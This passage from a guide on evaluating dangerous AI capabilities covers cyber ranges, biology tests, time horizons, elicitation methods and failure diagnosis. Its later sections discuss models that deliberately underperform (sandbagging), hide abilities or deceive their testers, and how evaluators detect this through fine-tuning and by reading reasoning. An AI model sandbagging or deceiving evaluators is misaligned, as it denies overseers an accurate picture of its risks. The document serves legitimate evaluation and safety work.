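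*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps of the attack into nine milestones. The task is to steal data from a protected internal database. The model has a standard set of hacking tools, and it explores the network, exploits flaws, steals login details, moves from machine to machine and works out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

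AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from both kinds of test for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges, though no model could solve any before April 2025. It solved more than 85% at the easier apprentice level, but UC Today noted that other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored about the same. The range separated the models much more clearly, with Mythos Preview completing an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaging 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

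Isolated challenges can hide large differences in how well models carry out long attacks. Suppose one model succeeds at any single step 95% of the time and another 99% of the time. On isolated challenges the two look almost equal, but the first would complete 32 steps in a row about 19% of the time (0.95^32) and the second about 72% (0.99^32). This calculation assumes that one failed step ends the attack, whereas in a real attack a model can retry the step or find a way around it. Isolated challenges also don't test whether a model can join steps together, choose the next target or keep track of the work for hours.

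AISI points out that the range has no active defenders, lacks defensive tools that companies often have, and doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with network access. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it network access. For the hospital scenario, the range covers moving between machines quite well, but it gives no direct evidence about disabling backups because the model's goal is to steal data.

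Long tasks can also hide abilities, because a model may get stuck before it reaches the steps that test them. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-network section, so AISI warned that the result doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. Evaluators could test this directly by starting a new run past the point where it got stuck.

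Gekker and colleagues recommend combining narrow and broad tasks in most cases. A set of short challenges can cover dozens of types of flaw with little effort, whereas a cyber range tests one attack on one network in depth. They also suggest matching the score to the threat model. If the threat is a model acting alone, the score should measure whether it completes the task. If the threat is a person using the model, the score should also count partial success, since the person may be able to do the missing steps.

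### Biology questions, agent tasks and laboratory work

Most published biology tests are question sets. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model called CWM, describes several. For ProtocolQA, the question writers change or delete a step in a published laboratory protocol and describe the faulty result, and the model chooses the correction from a list. SeqQA has 15 kinds of routine problem about DNA and protein sequences. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, the model troubleshoots virus experiments. A companion test covers practical work with the human pathogens that biosecurity experts worry about most.

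The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are closer to laboratory work than a textbook quiz is, but they make the task easier by stating that something has gone wrong and supplying the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem and work out which details matter. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

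Evaluators narrow the coverage further when they test a model that can't process images. The Beam evaluators dropped 172 of the 279 virology questions (62%) because those questions require images. A score on the remaining 107 doesn't show whether a model can diagnose a problem from a photograph. The CWM evaluators report 101 questions in their subset, so even two "text-only" scores on this test may not be comparable.

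Agent tasks require the model to produce something that works. In spring 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 short computational biology tasks. An agent task can test whether a model chooses suitable software, handles messy data and recovers from its mistakes. It doesn't test hands-on lab work, such as keeping a culture free of contamination.

Only laboratory studies include that physical work. They are slow and expensive, so each covers only a few procedures, and the models may be out of date by the time the results appear. The 153-person trial described earlier tested models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for models from late 2026. Question sets, by contrast, are quick enough to run on every new model.

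### How the answer format changes the result

The answer format of a question set can change the results even when the subject stays the same. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives a clear example from OpenAI's system card for o3, a model released in April 2025. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test in a format where the model chooses one answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio's recommended format, published after the system card, requires the model to select all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

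Guessing is less likely to succeed in the harder format. With five options and one correct answer, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time. If any combination of the five could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and it is right about 3% of the time. A model with partial knowledge also does better in the easy format, because it can often rule out the obviously wrong options. The format may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of scores, since OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

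A developer that clears a new model by comparing it with an accepted one, as in the relative capability assessment described earlier, would have found no increase in virology ability from o1 to o3 with the easier format, but a nine-point gain with the harder one.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have become saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer separated the models. Scores can level off as low as 59% if the remaining questions contain errors or depend on something that neither model knows. Chance could also have hidden a real improvement, because with about 280 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent scores of 59% is about eight points.

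The formula from educational testing given in the first section, known as the item response formula, shows how saturation works:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item separates two models best when its difficulty (b) lies between their abilities (θ). For example, with a steepness (a) of 1, models with abilities of 4 and 6 succeed 98.2% and 99.8% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, so evaluators would need a great many such items to tell them apart. On an item of difficulty 5, the same models succeed 27% and 73% of the time. Requiring models to give every correct answer to a question raises b, which can make an old set of questions informative again.

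Saturation also affects much harder tests. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges, and that the newest models had saturated AISI's test environment. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. A model that completes a saturated test has at least the ability the test requires, but evaluators can't use the test to rule out greater ability or to measure how much the next model has improved.

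### Predicting success on untested tasks

No set of tasks fills every cell of the grid, so evaluators often want to predict the missing scores from the ones they have. They can do this with the item response formula if they know how difficult the new task is and if success on it depends on the same ability. They normally estimate a task's difficulty from how often models solve it, which is impossible for a task no model has tried.

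METR, a research group that tests AI agents, avoids this problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the researchers estimated the times for 21. Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues marked each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this curve:

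P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This formula has the same form as the item response formula, but the time t that a person takes to do a task replaces the task's difficulty, and the model's time horizon h replaces the model's ability. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The parameter β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

On this suite, METR's readings for Claude Opus 4.5 were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so

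β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585

For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes, and

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.585 × ln(289/480))) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.297)) = 0.43

The model should therefore complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks, even though its 50% horizon is under five hours. Its success rate falls slowly because β is small, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by only a third. A reader who treated the 50% horizon as a limit would badly underestimate the model. But the 43% is an average over tasks like METR's. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, so Opus 4.5 could complete a particular eight-hour task nearly every time or never.

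The prediction also depends on the shape of the curve. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes, and its predicted success on eight-hour tasks would fall from 43% to 26%.

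The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. A January note from METR (2026) gives 1 hour 49 minutes as the lower end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5, and its author could not tell whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The online essay *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fall between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on them, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the case for exponential progress also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't make the estimate for any single model more precise.

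METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR, 2026). The larger suite narrowed the intervals but also changed the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models measured on both versions. Where one model's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Horizons from the two versions therefore shouldn't go on the same chart without an adjustment, and seven models are too few to estimate that adjustment well.

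Even the new suite has no task longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The formula still produces a probability of success for any task length. For example, it gives Opus 4.5 an 11% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month (167 working hours), but METR has never tested a model on such a task.

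### One general ability or several

Task length is a useful measure of difficulty only among similar tasks. When METR applied the same method to other domains, it found horizons in mathematics roughly similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on those tasks. Kwa and colleagues also found that models do worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. Messier tasks include those where the environment changes or resources are limited.

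How long a task takes depends on who does it. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An evaluator who describes a hacking task as "eight hours long" therefore needs to say what kind of person would take that long.

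The wider dispute is whether a single general ability explains most of what models can do. Researchers study it with factor models, which treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus noise:

score of model i on test j = w₁ⱼ f₁ᵢ + w₂ⱼ f₂ᵢ + … + noise

Each f is a model's level on one factor, and each w is the weight of that factor in a given test. If one factor dominates, a model's results on some tests are a good guide to its results on others.

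Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 12 benchmarks, using 96 model configurations from a public leaderboard that had scores on all of them. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on benchmarks of economically useful work. Zhu cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests. Kwa and colleagues found about the same average correlation between tasks in METR's suite.

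These correlations may largely reflect differences in model size. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, but it wouldn't identify the best reader in a class. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor among language models is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which then determine the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which forecast performance from size.

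Zhu found a similar pattern with release date, which tracked the main factor closely. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no drop. Zhu's statistical rule supported only one factor, yet predictions using three factors explained 81% of the variation on the economic benchmarks, compared with 77% for the simple average. This modest advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Other studies have reported three or eight factors, partly because they used different rules for counting them.

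The evidence for a general ability is therefore good enough to predict that a much larger or newer model will usually do better on most tests. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular model is unusually good at virology or hacking for its general level, which is what a safety evaluator usually needs to know. A developer might have trained the model heavily on security problems, or kept virology papers out of its training data. Zhu's benchmarks also measure academic knowledge, coding, work with long documents, instruction-following and paid professional work, rather than the ability to cause harm.

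Evaluators can test such a prediction before they rely on it. Following Zhu's approach, they would leave out one group of tasks, predict several models' scores on it from their scores on the other tasks, and compare the predictions with the real scores. If the predictions are accurate for several groups of hacking tasks, evaluators have reasonable grounds for a claim about an untested hacking task of similar difficulty. They have much less reason to trust a prediction about a harder task or a different kind of work. Zhu adds that if the existing tests don't represent an ability at all, evaluators need an outside standard. To predict laboratory skill from written questions, for example, they would need laboratory results.

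## Bring out what the model can do

Even well-chosen tasks give a misleading score if the model doesn't show its full ability on them. Elicitation means getting the model to show that ability, and the elicitation gap is the ability that remains hidden. This gap can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. Evaluators who test a model without elicitation may therefore report results equivalent to those of a much smaller model.

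### The model version and the prompt

Developers usually train a public model to refuse dangerous requests. Some also keep a helpful-only version, which follows instructions without refusing. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommendations for developers, advises testing the helpful-only version with no additional safeguards running. This takes little effort if the developer already has such a version, but outside evaluators need the developer to give them access. They can stop looking for a more compliant version once none of the failures are due to refusals.

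Evaluators also need to know exactly which version of the model they have, since only the later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's cyber ranges. The same version can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, warns that hosts may limit the length of the input or store the model's numbers less precisely, which can materially change its capabilities.

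The prompt is the easiest thing to change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without altering their meaning and gave them to 13 models. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five percentage points. But for up to 23% of the questions, the answer to the original wording was marked differently from the most common answer across all the wordings. Models often failed a question in one wording and answered it correctly in another. The questions were harmless and the models mostly small or old, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Evaluators still face the same problem, because a malicious user can reword a question until the model gets it right.

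Counting a question as solved if the model answers any wording of it correctly can also overstate ability. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a model that makes a new random guess for each of ten wordings has an 89% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.8^10). Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the best wording on practice items and using only that wording for the final score. They have tried enough prompts when several quite different ones give about the same result on the practice items.

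### Reasoning, tools and scaffold

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning generally raises scores, especially in advanced mathematics, but it costs more because the model produces more tokens (the words and parts of words it reads and writes). Scores can also stop improving as reasoning increases. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per response because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaked at that level. Evaluators can find the useful limit by raising the setting until the score levels off, but they need to do this separately for each domain.

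Tools determine how far a model can act on what it knows. For example, Meta used its CyberSecEval 2 tests, published in 2024, to argue that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Later that year Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, including a debugger for examining programs as they run. One set of results rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accepts that the model wasn't dangerous but points out that Meta's tests had given no good reason to believe that it wasn't.

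Whether to allow internet access is a harder decision. An attacker has it, so a test without it may underestimate the model, but a model with access can look up the answers. The International Network advises turning it off where the task doesn't need it. Evaluators can sometimes supply an offline copy of the manuals that a real user would consult. They also read the failed runs to check that none failed because a tool was missing or broken.

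The scaffold determines how the model uses its tools, what it remembers, and when it checks its work. Building a good one mostly takes engineers' time. Anthropic and METR got very different results from the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, on a subset of RE-Bench, the machine-learning research tasks mentioned earlier. On the scale they used, 0 is the quality of the starting code and 1 is that of a strong reference solution. METR's 2024 score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.51. In 2025, Anthropic published scores of 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. The gap between the two teams (0.30) was therefore ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models (0.03).

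Stein-Perlman takes this as a sign of poor elicitation at Anthropic. That is plausible, but Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and differences in time limits or scoring could explain some of the gap. Either way, someone who saw only Anthropic's numbers would have had a poor idea of what Sonnet 3.6 could do.

Evaluators can check a scaffold by running it on a general benchmark, as *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests. If the model scores well below its best published result, something in the setup is probably limiting it. A good score is less informative, since a scaffold that works well for ordinary programming may still work badly for hacking.

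### Repeated attempts

A model that fails a task may succeed on the next try, because it chooses its words partly at random. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which evaluators call pass@k, is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

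A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. According to Stein-Perlman, it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

The formula fails if attempts are not independent. Suppose a model solves one task out of 20 every time and never solves the other 19. Its average success rate is 5%, but it will still have solved only one task after 50 attempts at each. Evaluators therefore need to calculate pass@k for each task separately and then average the results. Attempts at a single task can also share a cause of failure that retrying won't fix, such as a broken tool or missing knowledge. But a user who reads the failed attempts and improves the prompt may do better than the formula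 predicts.

Calculating pass@k from a few runs is also risky. One success in 20 runs suggests a 5% success rate per attempt, but the 95% interval extends from about 0.1% to 25%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts could then be anywhere from 1% to 94%. If resources allow, evaluators should repeat the full set of k attempts many times and count how many sets contain at least one success.

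Giving a model repeated attempts is realistic if an attacker could retry quickly and easily, would lose nothing by failing and could recognise a success. The hospital gang meets all three conditions while it practises on its own copy of the hospital's software. Inside the real network, a failed attempt may alert the security staff. For a novice trying to grow a virus, each attempt takes weeks, and ten different protocols are of limited use to someone who can't tell which is correct. A fairer test in the novice's case would have the model write several protocols and choose one, and would score only that one.

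Multiple attempts are also worth testing when the attacker has only one. Anthropic previously planned to run ten attempts per task and count a single success as a pass, reasoning that a model that passes 10% of the time could probably be improved easily to pass much more often. On this view, pass@10 is an early warning, and evaluators shouldn't present it as the success rate users will see. Testing costs rise in proportion to the number of attempts, so it is sensible to stop at the number the attacker could make, or when further attempts stop solving new tasks.

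### Token budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt. Agents use many tokens because they repeatedly reread their instructions, earlier work and tool output. An evaluator who sets the budget too low will record a failure when the model has only run out of tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, tested models from November 2025 and earlier with unusually large token budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To illustrate the effect on a safety decision, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate of about 5.4 points per doubling,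 the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

The runs were fairly cheap. At 50 million tokens, they cost AISI about $10 each on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking challenges in AISI's later study would cost $3,550 per model.

Newer models gain more from a large token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' 80% time horizons on cyber tasks. For the best current models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours as of May 2026, so the 14-hour estimate probably extends beyond anything the models attempted, and the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones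 first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Larger token budgets raise scores on some tasks but not others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared six models on five benchmarks outside cyber, with the same scaffold and five runs per task in each condition. Scores on difficult mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, scores on written biology questions may look more like those on HealthBench, since the model can't run an experiment to check its answer.

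The same study let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, and feedback on correctness made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of software repairs. Evaluators should therefore give the model only the feedback that a real user could give it. For example, a hacker can usually see at once whether an exploit works, but a novice asking about a virus can't tell the model whether its answer is correct.

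The researchers also compared one long run with several short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on question sets and least on tasks where the model keeps changing a persistent environment, such as a set of files. A long attack is more like those tasks, so several short runs are a poor substitute for one long run.

There are two ways to decide when a budget is large enough. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success:

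cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If 20 attempts at $10 each produce two successes, the cost is $100 per success. The cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular suggest setting the budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest. That is a good estimate of what an attacker with limited money would spend, but a government agency might pay far more for one success on a valuable target.

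AISI's other approach is to raise the token budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. It calls the result a "minimum informative budget" and is still working out how to define it. By this standard, even its largest tests have used too few tokens, because models on the cyber ranges were still making progress at 100 million. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks in ten attempts are therefore a lower bound on what it could do with a larger budget.

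### Runs that end too early

A large budget doesn't help if the model stops before using it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) examined this problem by running two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known, patched software flaws. Each run could last 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model. With the standard scaffold, a run ended as soon as the model declared itself finished or found no way forward, and more than 90% of runs ended this way.

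Kang and colleagues then changed the scaffold to prompt the model to continue, and also tested a new way of managing the record of a long run. The scores below are the average share of 16 verified abilities that a model showed at least once in three runs of a task.

| Model | Run ends when the model stops | Scaffold asks it to continue | Continues, with the new record management |
|---|---|---|---|
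| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.3% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 32.4% | 53.3% | 67.0% |

For DeepSeek, the average cost per run rose from $0.21 to $3.36 with simple continuation and to $2.82 with the new method. An evaluator who kept the standard scaffold would have saved about $3 per run but missed half of the measured ability.

These scores come from the 21 tasks on which Mythos Preview had already reached the highest level of success, so the tasks were known to be solvable by a model. On the other 20, simple continuation helped DeepSeek about half as much. The study also covers only two models and one piece of software, so the gap may be larger or smaller with other models or software.

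The study also complicates the advice to stop when gains run out. A flat curve shows that more turns with the same setup won't help, but a different setup may still reveal more. With simple continuation, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 abilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. An evaluator would reasonably have concluded that it had reached its limit, yet both models got further within the same 2,000 turns with the new record management.

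### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on examples of the kind of task in the test. It changes the model itself, so it can bring out abilities that no prompt can. *The Elicitation Game* compared elicitation methods on models trained to hide abilities, and it recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it. Combinations of prompting techniques were next best. Activation steering, which alters the signals inside a model as it runs, worked poorly.

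It is also the most demanding method, because evaluators need computing power, good examples, and access to the model's weights or a training service. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* also points out that a model may do worse by imitating people than by working in its own way. For example, AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, and training them on human demonstrations might remove that habit. Evaluators can instead reward the model for succeeding by any method, but then it has to find a successful method by itself.

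Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new ability. If a few dozen examples produce a large improvement, the model probably had the ability already, but if it takes many thousands, the model may have learned it from the fine-tuning. If a developer plans to publish the weights, any ability that others could teach the model is part of the risk, so evaluators should test a version trained for the dangerous task before release. If the model stays on the developer's servers, a newly taught ability matters only if users can fine-tune the model there or the threat model includes theft of the weights.

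Evaluators decide when to stop training by watching the score on tasks they left out of the training data. If that score levels off while the score on the training tasks keeps rising, the model is probably memorising.

### AISI's protocol

With so many settings to adjust, evaluators can easily end up with a score that reflects their persistence more than the model's ability. AISI published its protocol in July 2025 to make elicitation work more like a controlled experiment. Together with the International Network's guidance, which draws on it, the protocol amounts to these steps:

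1. Choose a baseline, such as the model with a plain prompt and basic tools, so that there is something to measure improvement against.
2. Decide what comparison to make and how to analyse it.
3. Divide the test items into three separate sets. A handful (two to five) are for exploration, 70–80% are for tuning, and 20–30% are for the final evaluation.
4. Try the model by hand on the exploratory items, read what it does, and run a small pilot to find faults in the setup.
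5. Improve the setup on the tuning items. Fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking it to reason step by step.
6. Fix the settings and run the evaluation items, which nobody on the team has looked at during tuning.
7. Record every setting tried and why the team kept or dropped it, including the changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

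The separate evaluation set matters because when a team tries many setups on the same items, the one that scores best may just have been lucky. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 25 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 69% on average by chance, but it will average only 50% on new tasks.

A random split may not be enough. If a set of hacking tasks includes five versions of the same flaw, and three of them end up in the tuning set, the team will have practised for the other two. Evaluators can prevent this by putting all versions of a flaw in the same set.

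Testing only on held-back items also makes the final test smaller. With 100 hacking challenges, the team might use 3 for exploration, 75 for tuning and 22 for the final test. As calculated earlier, it takes at least 29 random challenges to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that can find one flaw in ten. With 22, such a model would fail every challenge about 10% of the time. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. A team trying to rule out a capability would do better to tune on fewer challenges and keep more for the final test.

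An attacker like the hospital gang only needs a prompt that works on one target. Success on a tuning item is therefore evidence of danger even if the prompt fails on held-out items, as long as the team used methods the gang could use and didn't rely on knowing the solution, for example by hinting at where the flaw was.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how to argue that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber abilities, gives a rule for when to stop tuning. Evaluators keep tuning until they see no more spurious failures (failures that don't reflect a lack of ability) and further effort brings diminishing returns. The first condition is fairly easy to check by reading the runs, but the second depends on what the team thinks to try, as the early-stopping study shows, so it helps to have a separate team try to beat the final score.

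### How much elicitation is right

People disagree about whether elicitation should aim for the most that anyone could get from the model or the most that the actor in the threat model could get.

Evaluators who aim for the maximum don't have to guess who will misuse the model. Techniques that only experts know today may appear in a free scaffold next year, and criminals may soon be able to afford budgets that are too large for them now. But the maximum can also mislead. If a virologist spends a week writing the prompts, some of the expertise in the answers comes from the virologist, and a novice wouldn't get the same help. A developer that acted on this result might restrict a model that posed little danger in a novice's hands.

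AISI treats the malicious user as an experimental variable. Malicious users differ in how skilled they are at elicitation, how well they know the subject and can judge an answer, and how much computing power they can buy. Evaluators can therefore test the same model with a novice's simple prompts and with an expert's scaffold, and report both results.

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate two purposes of elicitation, which Redwood Research calls human-bounding and generalization-bounding. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could achieve with the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that didn't appear in the tests.

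To estimate the most that attackers could do with a model, evaluators compare themselves with those attackers. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who test a model as stand-ins for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are more skilled, so whatever they fail to get from the model, the terrorists probably can't get either. The comparison holds only for a fixed period, because methods for drawing out a model's capabilities improve. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests and respond to what it finds. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to anticipate everything that outside researchers might discover, and Redwood doubts that any team could stand in for all of them.

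When a model acts on its own, evaluators have no attacker to match. Redwood describes two ways for them to argue that they have come close to the model's real limit. They can prompt a helpful-only model and argue that its training removed any tendency to hold back, or they can fine-tune the model for the dangerous task and argue that this would have removed any such tendency.

Both arguments are weakest when there are few tasks. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the rest. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training may not correct it. Redwood therefore treats the effectiveness of elicitation as an empirical question, to be tested case by case.

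The EU's Code of Practice combines the two aims. Developers who sign it commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of missing abilities or of the model deceiving its testers. Their elicitation must also at least match what the relevant misusers could realistically do, as well as the tools and scaffolds the developers expect in normal use. For a threat from novices, the state-of-the-art requirement is stricter, because novices could manage far less. Matching the misuser may be harder when the threat comes from a well-funded government, which could have better methods than any published ones. The appendix that contains these commitments also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

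The right amount of elicitation also depends on the conclusion evaluators want to draw. To rule a capability out, they should use the strongest elicitation they can, because a model that fails with expert help and a large budget is unlikely to succeed for a novice with neither. To show that a particular actor could use a capability, they should use only the resources that actor would have. If the model succeeds only under conditions the actor couldn't arrange, the result is still a warning about better-equipped actors, and about what may be possible later if those conditions become easier to arrange.

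Ordinary criminals may also be able to afford more attempts than evaluators assume. At $10 a run, the hospital gang could buy 500 attempts for $5,000. If each independent attempt had only a 1% chance of finding a way into a practice copy of the hospital's software, the gang would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If evaluators gave the model only ten attempts, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them failed.

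## Find out why the model failed

A model will fail some tasks even after careful elicitation. Before evaluators count a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability, they have to consider three other explanations: the test may have a technical fault, the model may have refused, or the model may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

### Sort the failures

It makes sense to start with the explanations that are cheapest to check:

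1. Check the test itself. Run a known correct solution through the task and its scoring program. If that fails too, the fault is in the test. Then read the model's failed runs for missing tools, time-outs and correct answers in the wrong format.
2. Mark every run in which the model declined all or part of the task, and note whether the model or a separate filter stopped it. Repeat those tasks on a version without safeguards. If that version succeeds, the original failure was a refusal.
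3. Look for signs that the model held back. Its visible reasoning may mention doing so, or it may score lower than an earlier version did. A stronger check is to fine-tune it on one or a few correct examples and look for a large jump in the score, which would suggest a hidden ability.
4. Count the remaining failures as inability under the conditions tested.

A jump in the score at step 3 shows that the original score was too low, which is often all the evaluators need to know. It doesn't prove that the model held back on purpose, because poor elicitation can produce the same pattern.

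Faults are common enough to be worth searching for systematically. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using another Claude model to compare runs across its autonomy tests, which revealed problems with grading, answer formats and validation. Anthropic believed these problems did not change its overall assessment, since it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. Taking the best of 30 runs protects against intermittent faults, but not against faults that affect every run. Opus 4.6 also sometimes kept working after it had a correct solution and introduced bugs before submitting. An evaluator who looked only at the final submission would not have seen that the model could solve the task.

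Whether a mistake counts as a fault or an inability can depend on the threat model. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple errors, such as bad indentation in a Python script. A person working with the model could fix such an error in seconds, but if the threat is a model acting alone, the same error is a limitation.

### Refusals and corrected scores

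Suppose a model takes a biology test of 100 questions. It refuses 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its raw score, which treats refusals as wrong answers, is 45%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions it answered, is 45/60, or 75%.

Neither number shows how the model would have done if it had answered everything. If it would have got all 40 refused questions wrong, its score would have been 45%. If it would have got them all right, it would have been 85%. In general,

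score with no refusals = (1 − r)c + rq

where r is the share of questions refused, c is the accuracy on the answered questions, and q is the unknown accuracy on the refused ones. Here that comes to 0.45 + 0.4q. The corrected score of 75% is right only if q equals c, meaning that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused.

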